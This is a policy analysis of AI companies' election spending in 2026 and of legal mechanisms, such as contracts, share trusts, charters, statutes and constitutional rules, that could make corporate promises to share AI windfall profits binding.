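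*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two networks put $21.3 million into one Democratic primary in New York, about 42% of their total primary spending. One candidate, Alex Bores, had written the state's AI safety law. By NDTV Profit's slightly higher count, Public First spent about $15 million to help him and Leading the Future spent about $8 million to defeat him. He lost 39% to 35%. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had thus helped fund the defeat of a legislator who had passed safety rules, two months after OpenAI proposed audits and incident reports. The money was Brockman's, not the company's, and he withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after many OpenAI employees protested.

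Anthropic gave $20 million in February and another $20 million in July to Public First Action, the nonprofit at the centre of the Public First network. Anthropic (2026) says the money may pay only for public education and policy work, not for influencing elections. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reported that neither Anthropic nor Public First Action disclosed this limit at first, although several prominent newspapers had written that the money would fund super PACs.

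The limit on Anthropic's first gift matters less than it seems to, because money is interchangeable. Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). If the group would have spent $20 million of other donors' money on public education anyway, the gift freed as much as $20 million for elections. Anthropic also has a conventional political action committee, AnthroPAC, which gives to candidates of both parties. Employees fund it voluntarily and can each give up to $5,000 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

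Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts the total from AI companies, executives and investors at more than $180 million. It objects that a small group with a direct interest in the rules is helping to choose the people who write them, and that ordinary voters cannot compete. The total probably overstates election money, since Anthropic is among the donors it names, but the objection applies to donors on both sides. Even if Anthropic is right about safety, its critics could fairly ask why one company's view should get $40 million of publicity.

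The donors may have gotten less for their money than they hoped. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates for Congress won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates and 41 won, but many of the winners were in safe seats. It also spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then backed state AI rules that its funders oppose. Alex Jacquez of the Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, told Bloomberg that members of Congress will fear voters on this issue more than the industry's spending.

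Both networks fought mainly over safety rules and whether states may write them. Neither focused on a public wealth fund or a tax on AI profits. So their spending is good evidence of what the two companies' leaders want from regulation, but only indirect evidence of how much they want to share the gains.

### Five tests, applied to both companies

Readers can't observe a company's motives directly, but they can check what the company would give up under its proposal, how precise the proposal is, when it appeared, whether it matches the company's lobbying and political spending, and who controls the outcome. The table covers these points for OpenAI's April paper, Altman's offer of 5%, and Anthropic's June framework, along with the $200 million Anthropic committed to research.

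| Test | OpenAI's paper | Altman's 5% | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the proposer | Up to $2 million now, perhaps higher taxes later | $42.6 billion for shareholders, if it happens | $200 million, perhaps higher taxes later |
| Precision | No rates, thresholds or sums | A percentage but no published terms | Unemployment levels but no sums |
| Timing | Six months after OpenAI dropped its profit cap | First suggested in early 2025, reported in July 2026 | Five months before Anthropic's listing |
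| Consistency with lobbying | Poor on safety, no visible lobbying on taxes | Direct talks with officials, no known bill | Good on safety, no visible lobbying on taxes |
| Control of the outcome | OpenAI over the research, Congress over any tax | The government, on unknown terms | Anthropic over the research, Congress over any tax |

Anthropic is offering more money than OpenAI's paper does. Its $200 million is about a day's revenue at the third-quarter rate, while OpenAI's cash grants come to 13 minutes' worth. But Anthropic also counts the $200 million towards its Public Benefit Fund, so the company should get credit for that money only once. Altman's offer would cost far more than either, but OpenAI's shareholders have not yet given up anything, and he wanted rival companies to pay as well.

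Altman's 5% offer has the clearest number but the least documentation. Morin (2026) notes that CNBC, CNN and TIME confirmed the Financial Times report, but OpenAI has not published terms that would settle whether the shares carry votes or when the government could sell them. The offer isn't necessarily generous. The other figure in the debate is 50%, and by naming 5% early, a company may get everyone to bargain upwards from 5%.

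Timing is the weakest of the tests because both companies were preparing to sell shares, which makes almost any date in 2026 look suspicious. Altman's idea looks a little less suspicious because he suggested it to Trump more than a year before the Sanders bill and well before any listing. But OpenAI's timing is awkward because it removed the cap on its investors' profits in October 2025, six months before it invited governments to work out how to share such profits.

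OpenAI and Anthropic differ most clearly in whether their political actions match their proposals. OpenAI fought a bill that included audits and incident reports, then proposed both itself. Anthropic asked for binding safety rules and gave $40 million to a group that campaigns for them. That makes Anthropic's safety proposals look sincere, though a company that expected strict rules to protect its lead would have spent its money the same way. The two companies differ little on sharing AI's income, since neither has visibly lobbied for the taxes it suggested.

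Both companies could improve most easily by giving up some control over the money. OpenAI chose its grant recipients, and Anthropic wholly owns the fund that holds its $200 million. OpenAI also wants AI companies to help decide how to fill the wealth fund, which would give contributors a say in how much they contribute. Altman's 5% proposal would put shares in public hands, but it is unclear whether the government could hold any of these companies to an offer. Each company could let a public agency choose which research projects its money funds and publish every result, including any that recommended higher taxes on the donor.

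## What would make a commitment to share binding

Promising to share AI's gains costs a company little until the promise falls due, when keeping it becomes expensive. People have little reason to trust a promise that its maker will later want to break, which economists call a commitment problem. The problem affects Sam Altman's offer of 5%, the companies' share funds, and any tax that a later Congress could repeal.

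### Why a promise is cheaper to make than to keep

Suppose a developer has a 1% chance of earning a windfall of $1 trillion in ten years, and promises to give away 20% of it. The expected cost is $2 billion, or about $770 million today at a discount rate of 10% a year. If the promise brings goodwill worth $1 billion from customers, staff and regulators, the developer gains by making it.

A developer might promise to share its windfall, then find ten years later that keeping the promise would cost $200 billion. If breaking it would cost $30 billion in lost customers and staff, the developer's owners would be $170 billion better off breaking it. People who foresee this won't believe the promise when it is made, so it won't earn the developer goodwill. Even a developer that intends to keep its promise therefore needs a way to bind itself to it.

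With amounts in billions of dollars, the developer will keep the promise only if

R + p × (200 + L) ≥ 200,

where R is the damage to its reputation from breaking the promise, p is the chance that a court makes it pay in full, and L is its legal costs. With R at 30 and L at 1, p has to be about 85%. Few plaintiffs could be that confident against one of the richest companies in the world. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's analysis of English law, reaches a similar conclusion about the windfall clause. A developer can pay the full amount for certain, or break the contract and face some chance of paying no more than that plus legal fees. Lawyers call the second choice efficient breach.

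Public anger could enforce the promise in place of a court. If breaking it raised the chance of a 50% windfall tax by 40 percentage points, the expected loss would be $200 billion, and the developer would have no reason to do so. But a company that rich could spend heavily to prevent the tax.

Bova and colleagues call the windfall clause "highly credible", but only because firms in their model have no incentive to leave it in the middle of a race. They assume that the winner then pays.

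### Four questions to ask of any promise

A commitment is binding if someone other than its maker can enforce it and its maker cannot cancel it alone. Four questions help to test this:

1. Who can enforce it?
2. Who can change it?
3. What triggers it, and can the company influence the trigger?
4. What happens if the company restructures, sells its technology or moves?

The table applies them to seven kinds of commitment, ordered from weakest to strongest. The order is approximate, since a carefully written contract can be harder to undo than a company charter.

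| Form | Who can enforce it | Who can change it | Trigger | If the company restructures or moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Almost nobody | The company | Often vague | New owners can ignore it |
| Revocable pledge | Nobody | The donor | The donor's choice | Little effect on a personal pledge |
| Contract | The other party | Both parties together | An event the contract defines | Follows the company, but perhaps not its technology |
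| Company charter | Shareholders, or a state attorney general for a charity | Directors and enough shareholders | A rule in the charter | A conversion or merger can remove it |
| Shares held by an independent body | The holder | The holder | None needed | The holder normally shares in whatever replaces the company |
| Statute | The government | Congress and the president | A rule in the law | Reaches companies within the country's jurisdiction |
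| Constitutional rule | The courts | Very large majorities | A rule in the constitution | The same limit as a statute |

### Public statements and revocable pledges

When Google filed to go public in 2004, it said it intended to put about 1% of its equity and profits into a foundation, and O'Keefe and colleagues report that it did so the next year. By one critic's account, OpenAI largely failed to keep its promise to give 20% of its computing power to its superalignment team. Google's promise came due within a year, before its owners had much reason to change their minds.

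Public statements have some legal weight. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and investors can sue over misleading claims. This gives companies a reason to be frank about promises they might not keep. Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares, and the company told investors in its filing that these pledges are revocable and not legally binding. At the listing price, 80% of their combined stake was worth nearly $120 billion, far more than the $71 billion in the company's Public Benefit Fund.

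Any founder who backed out of a pledge would face embarrassment and angry employees, and that pressure may well be enough. The Giving Pledge, in which billionaires promise to donate more than half of their wealth, relies on the same pressure. The Founders Pledge is a stronger model. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that it binds technology entrepreneurs to give a percentage of what they receive when they sell their shares. Anthropic's founders could make their own pledges binding by moving the shares into an irrevocable trust. They would keep control of the company, which comes from a separate share, but they could no longer change how much they give or, depending on the terms of the trust, who receives it.

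### Contracts: whether the windfall clause would hold up in court

A contract can make a commitment to share binding because someone else can sue if the firm breaks it. The windfall clause is the most carefully studied example, and the legal analysis of it begins with whether directors are allowed to sign it.

Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, allows directors to give away company money if the gift is reasonable. According to O'Keefe and colleagues, Delaware judges use the tax code's limit on deductible corporate gifts, 10% of taxable income, as a rough guide. In the one Delaware case that touched on the limit, the two sides valued a company's gift to a museum at 7% and at 15% to 17% of its net income. The court approved the gift without deciding which figure was right.

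Under the clause's proposed rates, payments stay below 10% of profit until a firm earns about $2.3 trillion a year. Payments on most windfalls would therefore pass the test even if a judge considered only the final amount owed. A judge would more likely consider the cost the firm expected when it signed.

OpenAI and Anthropic have another defence because both are public benefit corporations. A director who works for the charity that receives the money would probably lose the courts' deference, although directors have not lost it merely for sitting on the charity's board. Chinese company law directs firms to "bear social responsibilities", which would help a board defend such a gift but would not oblige it to make one.

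American courts don't usually enforce a promise to make a gift, because the recipient gives nothing in return. The promise becomes an ordinary contract if the recipient takes on duties, such as running programmes or publicising the firm's donations. Courts are also more willing to enforce promises to charities. In a standard legal illustration, a donor promises a university $100,000 in five instalments and dies after paying two, and the estate has to pay the rest. California and New York expect the charity to have acted on the promise, but O'Keefe and colleagues think that setting up an organisation to distribute the windfall would meet this requirement.

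Under Delaware law, shareholders who object would have about three years from the signing to sue, even if the first large payment were decades away, because the courts treat later payments as debts, not new wrongs. Judges are also reluctant to cancel the contractual rights of an innocent third party. In 2012 a Delaware judge thought shareholders challenging the sale of the energy company El Paso would probably win, but refused to rewrite the agreement because the buyer, Kinder Morgan, had never accepted the new terms.

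### How a company could escape its contract

Some ways of avoiding the commitment are easy to block. The clause can count the whole corporate group's profits, and a firm would break the law if it ignored a binding debt and paid everything out in dividends first.

Selling the technology is harder to prevent. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a sale at full value wouldn't help shareholders, because the price would count as profit under the clause. That holds for a single very large payment, but the clause assesses each year's profit separately and requires payments only when it exceeds $120 billion. A developer could license its best model to an outside company for $100 billion a year, collect $1 trillion over ten years and owe nothing.

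The charity might argue that such a deal violates the duty of good faith, which Delaware reads into every contract. West explains in *The ‘Officious Bystander’ and the Implied Covenant of Good Faith* that this duty is extremely limited and mostly supplies terms so obvious that nobody thought to write them down. Recent disputes over earn-outs (extra payments to the sellers of a business if it does well) involve a similar problem, because the party that owes the money also controls whether it falls due.

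Nossaman's *Delaware Courts Sharpen Focus on Earn Outs* (2026) contrasts two earn-out disputes. In one, Johnson & Johnson owed the former owners of a surgical-robot business money if a robot won a specific type of regulatory clearance. The regulator closed that route, and the Delaware Supreme Court would not use the duty of good faith to fill the gap in the contract, since the parties could have foreseen the risk. In the other, a buyer had agreed in writing who would keep operational control of a video-game studio, and a court enforced those terms. Because courts may not fill gaps the parties could have foreseen, a windfall clause should name the kinds of sale and licence it bans.

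A successful lawsuit may also recover too little. Suppose that, before any windfall, a developer breaks the contract by selling its technology to a buyer unaware of the clause. English courts would not cancel the sale, and would base damages on the value of the chance that the charity had lost. If the true chance of a $200 billion payment was 30%, the charity lost $60 billion. A judge who put the chance at 1% would award $2 billion, and one who considered a windfall "remote speculation" would award nothing.

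*The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* suggests letting a panel of experts, agreed in advance, set the damages, but a developer would want sceptics on the panel. The parties could also state in the contract that a windfall is a real possibility, though an English court might then strike out the damages as a penalty. Making the developer owe shares instead of money is more promising, because English judges treat some company shares as unique and so are more likely to order a company to hand them over.

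O'Keefe and colleagues admit that the Windfall Clause alone probably can't stop a firm that deliberately flouts its legal commitments. They also worry that a company making enough money to trigger the clause could bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers.

### A company's own rules: OpenAI's profit cap

In 2019 OpenAI set up a commercial arm that limited how much its investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. If a $10 million investment would otherwise have paid $5 billion, the investor would get $1 billion and the nonprofit would get $4 billion.

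OpenAI lifted the cap after six years, when it turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, as Minutes notes. The nonprofit received a stake of about 26% in the new company.

The exchange leaves the nonprofit better off in ordinary circumstances but far worse off if OpenAI becomes extremely rich, which is the case the caps were meant for. Suppose the caps would have let investors and employees collect $1 trillion in total before the nonprofit received anything. If the company eventually paid out $1.2 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $200 billion under the caps and would get $312 billion from a 26% stake. If it paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the caps and would get $2.6 trillion from the stake.

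OpenAI's profit cap had a precise trigger and protected the nonprofit's share, but the nonprofit's own directors, who also oversaw the business, could agree to give the cap up. The main outside check came from the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a charity, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Fortune (2025) called Delaware's decision not to object a critical regulatory hurdle for the conversion.

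The attorneys general used that power mainly to protect the nonprofit's control and its safety mission. OpenAI had planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business but changed course after they intervened. Delaware agreed not to object in return for a commitment that the nonprofit alone would appoint the company's directors and could remove them. On safety and security, the directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can stop the release of a model even if the model is within the company's own risk limits.

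The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI is a binding commitment. A San Francisco court settles disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change in the company's mission or a move of either headquarters out of California. The company must also provide the nonprofit with staff, models and other services for free. If the two disagree about what the nonprofit reasonably needs, the nonprofit's board decides.

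None of the memorandum's 28 paragraphs limits what investors can earn or sets a minimum that the nonprofit must give away. The notice period gives the attorney general time to go to court, but not a veto. The nonprofit keeps control only while it holds a special class of shares, which its board may choose to give up. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes a critic, Robert Weissman, who called that control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

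Company rules can also weaken when a company moves to another state. TripAdvisor's shareholders challenged its plan to move from Delaware to Nevada, whose law gives directors and controlling shareholders more protection. According to the law firm Willkie (2026), a lower court applied its strictest standard of review, but the Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision. Delaware courts now defer to a decision to move if it is made on a "clear day", with no lawsuits pending and no concrete special benefit for insiders. A developer that expected a fight over its windfall could therefore move years earlier. Its contracts would normally still bind it, but its shareholders might lose their rights under Delaware law.

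### Shares that have already changed hands

A company can't go back on a promise to share its gains once an independent body owns the shares. The foundation that owns the food company Newman's Own, for example, receives all of its profits. Anthropic, by contrast, wholly owns the fund that holds its 5%, so it could in principle reverse the commitment. The OpenAI Foundation is a separate owner, but it shares directors with the company.

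A small shareholder also needs protection against dilution. Suppose an independent trust owns 50 million of the 1 billion shares in a company worth $100 billion. The trust's holding is worth $5 billion. If the company sells new shares at the market price, the trust owns a smaller percentage of a richer company and loses nothing. If the company instead gives 250 million new shares to its executives, the share price falls from $100 to $80 and the trust loses $1 billion.

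The trust could ask for a contract that entitles it to extra shares whenever insiders receive them cheaply. Since 2024, Delaware law has expressly allowed companies to make contracts with their shareholders for whatever minimum payment the board sets, according to Willkie (2025). The contract could also require the trust's consent before the company sells its most valuable technology.

### Statutes and a voluntary accord

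A tax set by statute binds companies because they can't opt out, and the government can collect it from whoever owns the business next. But a later Congress can repeal it. Congress taxed windfall profits from crude oil in 1980, after prices had soared, and repealed the tax in 1988. A later Congress could also repeal the Sanders bill if it became law.

The incentive to seek repeal grows with the money at stake. A company that owed $200 billion a year could justify spending up to $2 billion for a one-percentage-point better chance of avoiding one year's bill. That is hundreds of times what Anthropic and OpenAI together spent on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2026.

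People who receive payments can lobby to keep them, too. Social Security has lasted since the 1930s largely because tens of millions of voters depend on it. Workers have no contractual right to their benefits, as the Supreme Court ruled in *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960). Congress can make a payment more secure by depositing it in accounts that people own. A later Congress could stop new deposits into Trump Accounts, for example, but it would find it much harder to take back the money children already have in them.

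Congress can also bind the government by contract. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable for damages after a new law broke its earlier promises to savings banks. A company that gave up shares in exchange for a contractual limit on future taxes might have a similar claim. But this would mostly protect companies, since ordinary dividend recipients sign no contract.

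The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a useful comparison because it is voluntary, although it concerns safety rather than income. Companies signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. On 3 December the White House announced that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

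Unlike most promises to share AI's gains, the accord has named participants and dates that anyone can check. It also took far less time than a law would have. But a court can't order a company to honour a voluntary commitment, and a company could drop out if it was willing to anger the president. A similar accord on sharing might quickly get each developer to pledge a percentage. Its strength would depend on whether this president and the next still cared about it when the money arrived.

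### A constitutional rule: Alaska's fund and its dividend

A constitution is much harder to change than a statute, but it protects only the commitments written into it. Alaska's voters amended their constitution in 1976 to create the Permanent Fund. The state must invest the fund's principal and cannot spend it. The fund's dividend is not protected this way, because legislators created it later by ordinary law.

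In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for Alaska's Permanent Fund dividend, and each eligible Alaskan received $1,022. State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued. They argued that the law already directed part of the fund's income to dividends, so the governor had nothing to veto. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them in 2017. It held that the constitution lets the state set aside royalties for the fund, but doesn't exempt the fund's income from the usual rule that legislators must approve spending each year. Since then, the dividend has depended on what legislators and the governor decide each year.

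Alaska could also protect the dividend by amending its constitution, which requires two thirds of each chamber of the legislature and a majority of voters. A federal amendment would normally need two thirds of each house of Congress and the approval of 38 states. If an amendment set the payout too high, the fund would keep shrinking, and legislators could not lower the payout by ordinary law.

### A clause that would pass

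A company could make a much stronger promise without waiting for Congress by combining a contract with a transfer of shares. The clause might have five parts.

1. **Shares now.** The company issues non-voting shares to an independent trust, equal to 5% of the enlarged total. Nobody who works for the company or sits on its boards can be a trustee.
2. **More shares after a windfall.** If the company's average market value over a year exceeds $5 trillion, it issues enough new shares to give the trust 5% of the first $5 trillion and 20% of everything above it.
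3. **Enforcement.** The trust can ask a court to order the company to issue the shares, and the company pays the trust's legal costs. An outside organisation can sue the trustees if they misuse the money.
4. **Changes.** Any amendment needs the consent of the company, the trustees and a court.
5. **Sales and moves.** The clause binds subsidiaries and successors, wherever they are registered. The company cannot sell or exclusively license its leading models unless the buyer signs the clause. A public register records the trust's claim, so buyers cannot plead ignorance.

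Most parts of the proposal adapt existing ideas. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest basing payments on market value, which a company can't easily lower without upsetting its shareholders. They also discuss payment in shares and the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne's idea of giving an outsider the right to sue a charity's managers. They would also give the recipients access to any AI that might help the company in court.

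The table shows what the trust would own if a company worth $1 trillion rose to each new value and stayed there. Private owners hold 950 million shares throughout.

| Company's value | Trust's shares | Trust's percentage | Value of the trust's shares | Left for private owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 50 million | 5% | $50 billion | $950 billion |
| $5 trillion | 50 million | 5% | $250 billion | $4.75 trillion |
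| $10 trillion | 136 million | 12.5% | $1.25 trillion | $8.75 trillion |
| $20 trillion | 184 million | 16.25% | $3.25 trillion | $16.75 trillion |

Private owners keep $80 of every additional $100 above $5 trillion, so they never gain by holding down the company's value. The company pays in shares, so it doesn't need cash. If it refuses to issue them, a judge has to look up a market price and order a transfer, without estimating anyone's chances of a windfall. This simpler ruling raises p, the chance that the company has to pay in full, which makes breaking the promise much less attractive.

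### What the clause would cost

The owners would lose $50 billion on the first day. If the company had a 10% chance of being worth $10 trillion in ten years, the later shares would cost them about another $29 billion in today's money. Directors would struggle to call that a trivial gift, so they would be wise to ask shareholders to approve it. The company might also find it harder to raise money, since investors could prefer a rival that had not signed.

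The trigger would sometimes produce unfair results. If the company's value averaged $10 trillion during a boom and then halved, the trust would hold shares worth $625 billion instead of $250 billion, and the other owners would bear the difference. Averaging over three years would reduce the problem but delay the payments, perhaps until after many people had lost their jobs.

The clause would make it harder for a company in trouble to rescue itself. A buyer might take over its models and staff only if the clause were removed. Getting the trustees and a court to agree to that could take months, and the company might run out of money first. The clause could allow a faster procedure in an emergency, but then the company would have a reason to declare one.

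Taxes raise a similar difficulty, because the owners would pay twice if Congress later imposed a heavy windfall tax. O'Keefe and colleagues would let an independent body decide whether a new tax should replace the clause. They would not want a poorly designed national tax to cancel a global scheme that worked well, and they concede that it would be very hard to write that distinction into the clause.

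The trust's purpose would need some flexibility as well. Trustees required to spend everything on retraining office workers might still have to do so in 2045, even if no office jobs were left to train for. They could review the purpose every ten years and ask the court to approve any change. The company would have no vote in that review.
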